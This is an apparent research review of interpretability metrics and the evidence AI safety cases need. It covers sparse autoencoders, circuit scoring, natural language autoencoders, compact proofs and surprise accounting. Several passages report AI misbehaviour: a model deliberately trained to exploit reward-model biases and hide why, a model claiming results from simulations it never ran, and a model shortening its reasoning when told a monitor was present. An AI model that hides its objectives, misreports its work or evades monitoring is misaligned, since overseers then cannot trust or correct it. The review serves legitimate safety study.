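Many researchers in the 2010s hoped that codes matching factors one to one would make later tasks easier. A system built on such codes might need fewer examples, make fairer decisions and work better on new combinations of familiar things.

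Locatello and colleagues tested whether predictors need fewer labeled examples when they learn from codes with higher scores, using the more than 12,000 networks they had trained to compare scores. For each network, they trained simple predictors to recover the factors from the codes, using 10 to 10,000 labeled examples. They defined sample efficiency as the accuracy with 100 examples divided by the accuracy with 10,000. Most scores correlated with accuracy on some of the image sets, but higher scores didn't reliably go with higher sample efficiency.

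Van Steenkiste, Locatello and colleagues (2019) found a more favorable result in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* They used the codes of 360 networks to train 3,600 models on puzzles similar to Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people choose the missing picture in a grid. Models that used more disentangled codes did better, especially when they had seen few examples.

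The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the first study measured sample efficiency, the ratio of accuracy with few examples to accuracy with many. Suppose one representation gives 40% accuracy with 100 examples and 80% with 10,000, while another gives 45% and 90%. The second is better at both sizes, yet both have a sample efficiency of 0.5. The tasks also differed. To solve a puzzle, a model has to work out which factors stay constant along a row, and separate codes probably help more with that than with predicting one factor at a time.

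*On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Abbati and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 12,600 networks. The researchers picked one factor as the target and an unrelated one as the sensitive attribute, then trained a classifier to predict the target from the codes. They measured unfairness by how much the classifier's predictions shifted with the sensitive attribute. Several disentanglement scores consistently correlated with greater fairness. Fairness is the outcome most closely tied to what the scores measure, because a classifier that relies on a code mixing the two factors picks up the sensitive attribute along with the target.

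In *The role of disentanglement in generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of variational autoencoder on two sets of simple pictures but left out some combinations of factors, such as squares in the right half of the picture. They then tested whether the networks could reconstruct the missing pictures. The networks could do so only in the easiest cases, however disentangled their codes were.

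Most of this evidence consists of correlations across networks, so the cause is unclear. MIG falls when a representation loses a factor, so networks with a high MIG may do better simply because they kept more information. Montero and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment by giving perfectly disentangled codes to the half of the network that produces images. It still failed on the harder combinations of factors, so the codes didn't cause the failure.

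### Routine scores for sparse autoencoders

Developers of sparse autoencoders usually report how accurately the features reconstruct the activations, how many features are active at a time, and how many are dead (almost never active). These scores are easy to compute and may indicate whether the features are useful, so developers use them as proxies.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) applied the eight evaluations in *SAEBench* to more than 200 sparse autoencoders and concluded that gains on proxy scores don't reliably lead to better practical performance. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested sets of general and specific features, did slightly worse than others on the proxies but much better on tests of how well features separate concepts.

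*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why this can happen. Suppose a text about algebra has 3 units of a general "mathematics" direction and 4 units of a perpendicular direction for what is specific to algebra. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction has a total activation of 3 + 4 = 7. A single feature that points in the combined direction needs only √(3² + 4²) = 5. Both rebuild the activation exactly, but the single feature is sparser by both total activation and number of active features. Training therefore favors it, and the "mathematics" feature stays off for a text about mathematics. An auditor who relied on that feature to find mathematical texts would miss this one, despite the better sparsity score.

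Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined more than 600 sparse autoencoders for faults that routine scores miss. They had a language model describe each sampled feature from texts that strongly activated it. They then gave the model only the description and three new texts, and asked it to rank the texts by how strongly each activated the feature. Random guessing would give the right order one time in six.

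The model ranked all three texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contributed most to the total activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The gap is small, and two of the seven types of autoencoder didn't show it clearly. But it means the features that dominate an explanation are described slightly less well than the others, and an average that weights every feature equally doesn't show this.

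Dominant features were also more often redundant. One autoencoder had separate features for "the" and for possessives such as "whose", but both pushed the model's output in nearly the same direction. Zhang and Wang call this sharding. It can reduce the number of dead features without changing reconstruction or sparsity, so an autoencoder's routine scores can improve as its features become harder to interpret.

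Even scores meant to measure interpretability directly need testing. Zhang and Wang built 80 artificial features and wrote a correct description of each, along with a false one that swapped strong and medium activation. Their ranking test scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. A method that predicts activation on a ten-step scale did so for 67, and methods that check only whether a feature is on did so for at most 22. The test was designed to be difficult for these last methods, since the swap doesn't change when a feature is on, but a developer using one to choose between descriptions would have no warning that it can miss this kind of error.

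A more practical check is whether the score predicts the effect of deleting features. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, trained autoencoders on three image models. Their score is high for a feature if the images that activate it also activate many of the same other features. They deleted the features most relevant to a class of images, such as a type of animal, and measured how much a classifier's accuracy on that class fell.

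For CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the new score was more strongly associated with the drop than an older score was. The older score compares images using an outside model's similarity ratings, and it gave higher values whenever that model was CLIP, which rates most pairs of images as fairly similar. In other cases, the two scores were about equally good. This is the right kind of evidence for a score, but it covers only 18 autoencoder configurations per image model and one kind of deletion.

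### Choosing the better of two circuits

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether the better of two circuits of the same size gets the higher score on the usual measure. To run a circuit on its own, researchers keep the signals on its connections and replace all the others with signals from another prompt (resampling), average signals, or zeros. The score is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the whole model's outputs and the circuit's, and is higher when the two are closer.

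Geng and colleagues computed this score on 100 prompts. They then measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the whole model on 100 other prompts, always using resampling. For the task of completing a range of years, they counted sensible answers instead. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the higher score does worse on the new prompts. They made the pairs by swapping parts of known circuits for other parts of the model, so no search method influenced which circuits they compared.

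The table shows the share of pairs misranked for four tasks in ordinary language models.

| Task | Resampling | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with a name | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Completing a range of years | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing code documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Completing an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

With resampling, the score was a good guide to which circuit in a pair was better. When it misranked a pair, the higher-scoring circuit was on average only 1 to 4 percentage points worse. With zeros, the score misranked pairs on the year task more often than the roughly half expected by chance, and the higher-scoring circuit in those misranked pairs was on average about 26 points worse.

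The test on new prompts also uses resampling, so the high error rates for zeros may partly reflect a difference between two ways of running a circuit. Geng and colleagues defend the test by pointing out that known circuits did well on it. In ten small models with built-in mechanisms, the reference circuits matched the whole model's answers at least 97% of the time, and performance generally fell as the researchers replaced more of each circuit. These results support the test, but another way of running the circuits might still produce a different order.

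The score did worse on circuits that search methods had found. For four popular methods, it misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs on the same four tasks, even with resampling. This is probably because search methods already optimize for a high score, so the circuits they return have similar scores and the remaining differences are less informative about quality. Geng and colleagues also found misranked pairs with two other scores, which measure the margin between right and wrong answers instead of the whole distribution.

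They trace part of the problem to the replaced signals, which make the circuit's parts respond to inputs they wouldn't normally receive. In 100 selected cases of persistent misranking, restoring some of the model's original signals reversed the wrong order in 96 of them. Because they selected the cases, the result shows that replaced signals can cause misranking but not how often this happens.

### An audit with a hidden objective

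The test closest to a safety case is in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which gave an AI auditor natural language autoencoders to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. These autoencoders describe activations in words and are trained to rebuild the activations from the descriptions.

The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Reward models are networks that grade a language model's outputs during training. The target's training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes an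 earlier version of this exercise, in which three of four teams of human auditors found the objective.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested an AI auditor, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that could talk to the target model and use different sets of tools. The auditor succeeded if its report established that the target knew its odd habits exploited known biases of reward models. With the new tool but no access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without the tool, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders.

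This is a real improvement, although the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The tool helped an auditor that could search all the training data, but not one that could search only the data from the first stage of training, where a simple search quickly turned up the fictional study. The tool also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditor found.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed an earlier grading rubric to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. The change could have favored their tool, but it could equally have favored sparse autoencoders, which brought no reliable improvement.

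A sparse autoencoder can help in this exercise if its own training data include the documents about the fictional study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that auditors in earlier work succeeded with such an autoencoder but failed with one trained on other text. A reconstruction score measured on ordinary text would probably not show which autoencoder would be useful.

### Did success rise with variance explained?

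The audit compared auditors with and without the tool, not versions of the tool with different fractions of variance explained (FVE), so it doesn't show whether a higher FVE makes an audit more likely to succeed. The descriptions did generally mention reward-model biases more often as training went on, with an unexplained spike about halfway. The layer also mattered, because descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the general concept the auditor needed.

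Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared FVE with five simpler tests, in which they knew what a good description should contain. For each of three models, results improved as FVE rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one test, the version for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. Yet that version did best on four of the five tests despite having the lowest FVE of the three throughout training. FVE is therefore a poor basis for comparing explanations of different models, though this doesn't mean that a low FVE is an advantage, because the models differ in other ways.

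The small replication on Qwen2.5-7B is another case where a higher score did not mean more accurate descriptions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an FVE of 0.70 for its normally trained Qwen version and 0.61 for the Opus 4.6 version, but only 7.6% of the claims in the Qwen version's descriptions fitted the text. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes fitted, as did 28% of claims about people or other entities and 24% of claims about details. The comparison is rough because different language models judged the claims in the two studies, but the gap is large.

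Within one run of the replication, FVE rose to 0.70 during the last stage of training, but the share of claims that fitted the text fell from 21% to 7.6%. Descriptions usually end with a paragraph about the last piece of text the model read, and a version trained on that paragraph alone reached an FVE of 0.67. Most of the score therefore doesn't require the rest of the description to be right. The pattern may not hold for larger models, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

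Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked usefulness over a longer stretch of training. They trained 12 autoencoders on activations from Qwen3-8B, using four recipes with three random seeds each, and tested them on tasks modeled on audits. Results on all the tests improved sharply in the first 100 rounds of training. Over the next 400 rounds, the reconstruction score kept rising, but the test results diverged from one another.

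| What the description should reveal | Rounds 100 to 500 |
|---|---|
| A secret word the model is trained to keep | Kept improving for most of training |
| A concept the researchers inserted into the activations | Kept improving for most of training |
| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | No improvement |
| The age group of a blog's author | No improvement |
| The period in which a book was written | Declined |
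| The method the model used to solve a math problem | Declined |

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that where results declined, training had replaced useful information with information that improved reconstruction more. The simplest way to rebuild an activation is to quote the text that produced it, but an auditor learns nothing new from the quotation. One of their versions, which received activations from 12 consecutive positions in the text, quoted an average of 11 tokens (words or word pieces) in a row. It reached an FVE of about 0.8, while a network given only the last 12 tokens of the text, and no description, reached 0.64.

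The test with the misleading hint is the closest to what a safety case needs, because it involves predicting what the model would have done otherwise. The lack of progress on this test may mean that the activations contain little information about that. Bazzani and Mossing cite a separate study in which several tools, including natural language autoencoders, gave no advantage over reading the transcript alone when predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behavior.

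Replacing one score with another doesn't solve the problem by itself. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims and penalized false ones throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer false claims, apparently because they had become vaguer. Using the same rewards and penalties for only 50 rounds at the end made the claims considerably more accurate, with little loss on most other tests.

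### When a score is a good guide

The scores in these studies predicted usefulness best when conditions stayed mostly the same. KL divergence usually identified the better circuit when the researchers ran the circuits the same way in scoring and testing. FVE tracked usefulness early in the training of a single autoencoder. The scores predicted usefulness less well, or not at all, when the researchers changed how they ran the circuits, compared different models, or trained for longer.

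A developer who wants to use a score to choose between methods should therefore fix the model, layer, data and test procedure, then compute both the score and the outcome for a range of methods and see how well the two rankings agree. If scores and outcomes are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.5 means that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen methods is the better one about two-thirds of the time, and a correlation of 0.7 raises this to about three-quarters. Those odds are good enough to decide which method to develop further, but not to decide that a particular explanation is safe to rely on.

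The check should include methods that already score well, since a developer has to choose between them, and the circuits found by search methods were harder to rank than the edited ones. It also has to be repeated once anyone starts training on the score. If the outcome is easy enough to measure for every method, as it was in most of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, the developer can compare outcomes directly and doesn't need the score.

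## What evidence would a safety claim about understanding need?

A safety case is made up of a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is a statement of what must hold, for which system and in what setting. The evidence is test results, measurements and proofs, and the argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. Regulators of hazardous industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have long asked operators for safety cases.

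Suppose a developer claims that a chatbot will refuse requests for help with weapons wherever the public uses it. The argument might have three steps: the chatbot refused such requests in testing, an internal check for weapons caused those refusals, and the check works equally well on requests unlike the tested ones. The developer would cite an explanation with a completeness score of 0.98 to support the second step, but the score only shows that the explanation predicts the refusals in the test set. The developer still needs evidence that the check causes the refusals, and separate evidence that it works on other requests.

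### Interpretability in system cards

Developers usually publish a system card with a major new model, reporting its abilities, the tests they ran and the risks they found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes using natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words, to look for motives the model didn't state. An AI investigator looked for differences between transcripts and these descriptions. Claude grouped the findings, people reviewed the groups, and each behavior received a rating from one to five for how much the descriptions revealed about the model's motivations. This rating is a judgment, and Anthropic reports no completeness score or fraction of variance explained alongside it.

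In one example, the model wrote that one of its two game strategies had won "in my runs", but according to the descriptions of its activations, it had never run the simulation. A reader can confirm this without the autoencoder, because the chat contained no tools for running code. Another finding is harder to check. During a long simulated conversation with a dependent user, the descriptions repeatedly referred to a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. The only outside support is a brief passage, much later in the model's visible reasoning, about whether the scenario was a test.

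The investigator read only transcripts that Anthropic's behavioral monitoring had already flagged, and most of them came from an early version of the model. It could help explain known problems, but it couldn't rule out others that the monitoring had missed. Anthropic concluded that the findings didn't point to significant misalignment. It still raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

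Anthropic used interpretability in a similar way for the earlier Claude Mythos 5, and reported that the model was aware, while taking some of its reckless actions, that they were transgressive. The November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2 also has a section on the model's internals. Mowshowitz (2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*) calls the risk decisions in that card "a function of vibes", though he thinks most such decisions turn out well.

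OpenAI monitors its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write down before answering, and it monitored everything GPT-6 Astra did during internal use this way. A chain of thought is the model's own explanation, so the monitoring works only if the text reflects how the model reaches its answers. According to passages from the system card quoted by Gizmodo, Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and in one evaluation the model could shorten its reasoning disproportionately when told that a monitor was present. A week after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

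### EU documentation rules

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation. In the current text, as Mahale quotes it, the documentation must include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret the outputs. People subject to certain automated decisions also have a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role. None of these passages sets a metric or a minimum score.

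A provider could therefore file a circuit as part of its account of the system's logic. Mahale argues that such a filing has value only if a second analyst, given the same system and tools, would file a compatible one. This is why it matters that 73.2% of pairs of statements in the GPT-2 study differed.

General-purpose models such as Claude come under other parts of the Act, for which the EU has a code of practice. In its Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic explains how it complies with these rules and with California's law on frontier AI.

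### How much weight can interpretability bear?

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, and compared the tools he had in mind to a brain scan. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) want auditors, certifiers and insurers to use evidence about a model's internal mechanisms. They propose a framework for such audits but don't test it. They also warn of "explanation theater", persuasive stories about a model that fail under scrutiny.

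Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that interpretability can reliably rule out deception, but considers it useful as one safeguard among several. His view and Amodei's are more compatible than they sound. A tool that finds most problems would be very valuable, but a safety case that relied on it alone would fail if the tool missed a deceptive model.

### Evidence for the four claims

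A developer needs little more than the completeness score to show that an explanation predicts a behavior on the tested inputs. The score has to be measured on held-out prompts, using a decoder about as capable as the explanation's intended readers. If those readers are human reviewers, a direct trial in which only half of them see the explanation is better evidence.

A claim that each part of the explanation stands for one thing needs more evidence. High modularity and informativeness scores support it, but only for the factors the evaluator has labeled. The developer also has to state the assumptions that rule out rotated or scrambled parts and test the method on networks whose factors are known. Changing one part should then affect only the matching property of the output.

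The parts should also keep their meaning when a prompt is reworded. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the 20 most active features before and after paraphrasing. In one example, a small change in wording changed the dominant features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture. In the worst layer of GPT-2, about 8 of the 20 features remained after the most disruptive replacement of one word with a synonym, and about 2 remained after the whole sentence was rephrased. For a sparse autoencoder on Gemma 2, a newer model, the figures were about 15 and 10. Some of these changes may be accurate, because the model itself can respond differently to a paraphrase. GPT-2's next-word prediction changed for 21% of the single-word replacements.

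A low score can refute an explanation that is supposed to describe the model's computation, because a complete account of the computation would let a capable enough reader predict the output. Since a high score can't confirm the explanation, the developer also needs to intervene on the model's components, sometimes on several at once, and preferably after writing down the predicted effects. The results should rule out rival explanations that score equally well.

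The score contributes least to the claim that a dangerous behavior is absent, since an explanation that misses a trigger in one prompt in a million can still score 0.99998. Tests with planted behaviors at least show how often a search succeeds. The investigator in *AuditBench* succeeded in 58.0% of attempts with its best tool. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behavior, and a search with this success rate finds nothing. If the search never raises false alarms, the chance falls to

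0.10 × 0.42 / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) = 4.5%

This is useful evidence, but it is far from proof that the behavior is absent. It also assumes that naturally arising behaviors are as easy to find as planted ones, and a behavior may be harder to find if the model conceals it. A stronger case would need a bound that also covers untested inputs, or safeguards that work even if the behavior is present.

### Compact proofs

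One way to get such a bound is to turn the explanation into a mathematical proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wrote programs that take a model's weights and return a lower bound on its true accuracy. The explanation determines which shortcuts the program takes. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for grading any explanation of a model's internal mechanisms, because a tighter bound indicates a more accurate explanation and a shorter proof indicates a simpler one.

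A bad explanation weakens the bound but can't make it false, because the proof assumes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. A completeness score, by contrast, can be perfect even when the explanation misdescribes the model.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had a single layer, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The attention part of the network, which sets how much each number in the list counts, gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it. The network then copies the number with the most weight to the output.

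There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. A brute-force proof runs the model on all of them, which gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the model. Attention takes a weighted average, and the next proof uses this to show that a model gets a list right if it gets certain simpler lists right, each with at most three different numbers. The researchers call this proof cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

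Even shorter proofs don't check every combination of three values, so they rely on more worst-case assumptions. Suppose one term of a sum depends on x and y, and another on y and z. A quick method finds the lowest value of each term separately, even if the two occur at different values of y, so their total can be lower than the sum ever gets. The researchers reduced this error by moving the second term's average over z into the first term, so that only the variation around that average was minimized separately. The table shows how much this helped.

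| Proof | Proved accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Shorter than cubic, with the averaging step | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Shorter than cubic, without it | 34.9% | 2 million |

The cubic proof needed about four million times less computation than brute force, and its advantage grows with longer lists. Each extra number multiplies the computation brute force needs by at least 64, while the computation for the cubic proof grows only with the square of the list's length.

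The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee. On average, the models were wrong on about 13,000 of the 16.8 million lists, but the cubic bound allows about 787,000 errors. The bound would rule out a hidden trigger that made the model fail on 5% of lists, but not one that made it fail on 1%. For a safety case about rare failures, the failures that the bound can't rule out can matter more than the 95% accuracy it guarantees.

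The experiment supports the idea that better understanding improves a bound. Some of the short proofs assumed that a number's weight depends only on its size. Their bounds were tighter for models that fitted this assumption more closely, even when proof length was held constant.

Gross and colleagues can apply the same approach to any aspect of performance that has a formal specification, such as finding the largest number in a list. Refusing harmful requests has no formal specification, and neither does the full range of prompts that the public might send, so a developer would have to define both before starting a proof.

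### Bounds for larger networks

Worst-case errors also accumulate. Gross and colleagues could safely replace the table of attention weights with a simpler one. But when they simplified each of the matrices that produce the table and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large. This made the guaranteed accuracy useless, even though the actual errors mostly didn't reinforce each other.

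*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how this affects networks with many layers. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder but uses one list of features to rebuild the activations of several layers at once. The paper describes a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof, so that nobody has to write a new proof by hand for each model. At each layer, the limit on the error is

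new limit = K × previous limit + error added by this layer

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 2 in each of 12 layers, an error at the start could grow by a factor of 4,096 by the end.

Part of the added error comes from interactions between features. In a small model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature input to a neuron on average. Training the crosscoder to reduce interactions raised that share to 80% but also increased reconstruction loss by 20%. The resulting bounds are useful for certain single layers but uninformative about the whole model.

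Ladner and Althoff limit their guarantees to one layer at a time. They consider a whole region of activations around a test sentence, including points that no tested sentence produces, and compute a maximum for a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error in that region. Training to reduce this maximum lowered it by about 90% at one layer of GPT-2, but they could prove that only 2 or 3 of the 20 most active features would stay in place throughout the region. They built the region from activations observed at that layer because current methods can't follow a set of possible inputs through the full model.

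### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work on compact proofs but considers proofs unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to account for every possible interaction between a network's parts, including those that don't matter. ARC prefers heuristic explanations, which assume no further structure until someone points it out. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is the natural estimate if the digits look random.

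For the networks that find the largest number, ARC's heuristic estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were. However, someone may later find structure that overturns such an estimate. That is a serious weakness in a safety case, because a backdoor is the kind of structure that nobody has pointed out. ARC's answer is to search for structure during training, so that the explanation also accounts for how any backdoor got there.

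To grade these explanations, ARC adds two quantities in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation identifies but does not account for. The second measures how unlikely the behavior would still be if everything else were random. A lower total means a better explanation.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of logic gates that takes eight yes-or-no inputs and always outputs TRUE. The inputs feed into two halves with seven gates each, and a final gate combines the two results. The eight inputs have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations. If each output were a coin toss, getting TRUE every time would carry 256 bits of surprise.

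1. The final gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs. Pointing this out costs 1 bit, because it could equally have been an AND gate. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits, for a total of 107.25.
2. The NOT gates, which reverse a signal, follow a pattern. The two halves have 15 pairs of matching connections. In the first layer, exactly one connection of each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers both have one or neither does. Pointing this out costs 15 more bits. It makes the two halves slightly likely to disagree, so the chance of TRUE rises to 78.125%. The total is 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 bits, hardly an improvement.
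3. Wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. This costs 7 more bits for the seven pairs. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, it means that one half always outputs the opposite of the other, so one of them is always TRUE. No surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits.

Unlike the two partial explanations, the complete one is also a proof. ARC built the circuit by choosing one half at random and deriving the other half from it, so there is no further pattern to find.

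None of these explanations could have received a completeness score, because the score is undefined for a behavior that never varies. Many safety claims are about such behavior, for example that a model never helps with a weapon.

### Explanation as compression

Surprise accounting treats an explanation as a way to compress a record of the model's behavior. The compressed message contains the explanation, followed by whatever the explanation fails to predict. A good explanation makes the whole message shorter. ARC notes that this method closely resembles the Bayesian information criterion, a standard statistical formula that penalizes a model for each of its adjustable numbers.

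Recording the responses to the 1,000 prompts in the refusal example takes 1,000 bits. The weapon flag reduces this to 722 bits. Naming the flag takes about 10 bits if it comes from a list of 1,000 possible flags. Stating the refusal rates with and without a weapon takes about another 10 under the Bayesian criterion. The total is 742 bits, so the flag saves 258. A table that lists every response has a perfect completeness score but saves nothing, because the table takes 1,000 bits.

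Adding up surprise instead of averaging it also gives rare behavior more weight. Over a billion queries, missing the one-in-a-million trigger adds about 21,400 bits of surprise. Describing the trigger would probably take far fewer bits, so the explanation that includes it is better. This helps only if the data contain the trigger.

The main unresolved problem is that surprise depends on a reference class, the set of alternatives that the evaluator thinks could have occurred. In ARC's circuit, stating that the final gate is OR takes 1 bit if OR and AND are equally likely, but only 0.15 bits if 90% of comparable circuits end in an OR gate.

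The starting value of 256 bits is even more sensitive, because it treats every output as a separate coin toss. The evaluator could instead compare the circuit with random circuits of the same shape. At least one in 2²³ of these always outputs TRUE, because a random circuit has that chance of containing the complete pattern. The behavior then has at most 23 bits of surprise before any explanation, and the complete explanation saves no bits.

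For a language model, the reference class could be networks with random weights, networks trained on the same data, or all programs of a certain length. Each would give a different total, and there is no agreed way to choose among them. ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior, but that amount is hard to measure for a trained network.

Even very small networks can be hard to explain in this way. In early 2026, ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 adjustable numbers, or parameters, trained on simple tasks. The largest network that ARC considered more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. ARC had also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432, without success. GPT-2 small, the subject of many circuit studies, has about 124 million parameters.

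### A reporting protocol

Information scores will probably remain easier to compute than proofs or total surprise. A developer who includes an information score in a safety case can make the score much more informative by reporting it as follows.

1. Fix the claim, behavior, metric, decoder and test set before seeing any results. Mahale registered the plan for the GPT-2 study in advance, drafted an abstract for either outcome, and logged every later change with its date. The plan should fix the choices that affect the final statement. In that study, the method for disabling the rest of the model, together with the replacement data, accounted for most of the variation in circuit size, but the metric had the largest effect on what the filing would say.
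2. Report the guaranteed minimum from a decoder on held-out prompts, with a confidence interval. For the weapon flag, this means reporting "at least 0.24 bits, with 95% confidence" along with the estimate of 0.28.
3. Report the same score for a meaningless explanation. The developer can shuffle the explanations among the prompts and train a new decoder on them, or use random codes or a random circuit of the same size. Size has to match because Mahale's discovered circuits looked less stable than random ones until the comparison held size fixed, when the order reversed.
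4. Repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds and report every result. The seeds should cover the training of the explanation method and the decoder as well as the choice of prompts. In Mahale's study, the seed affected only which prompts the analysis used, so the small effect of changing it says nothing about the other sources of randomness.
5. Report the score for each subgroup that matters to the claim, such as each language or type of harm. If a model refuses half the prompts in each language, an explanation that is perfect for the 95% of prompts in English and worthless for the 5% in French can still score 0.95. Each subgroup also needs enough prompts of its own. With 50 prompts instead of 1,000, the guaranteed minimum for the weapon flag would fall from 0.24 bits to about 0.09. Someone who checks 20 subgroups at 95% confidence should expect about one of the minimums to be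 too high, so the confidence level for each has to be stricter.
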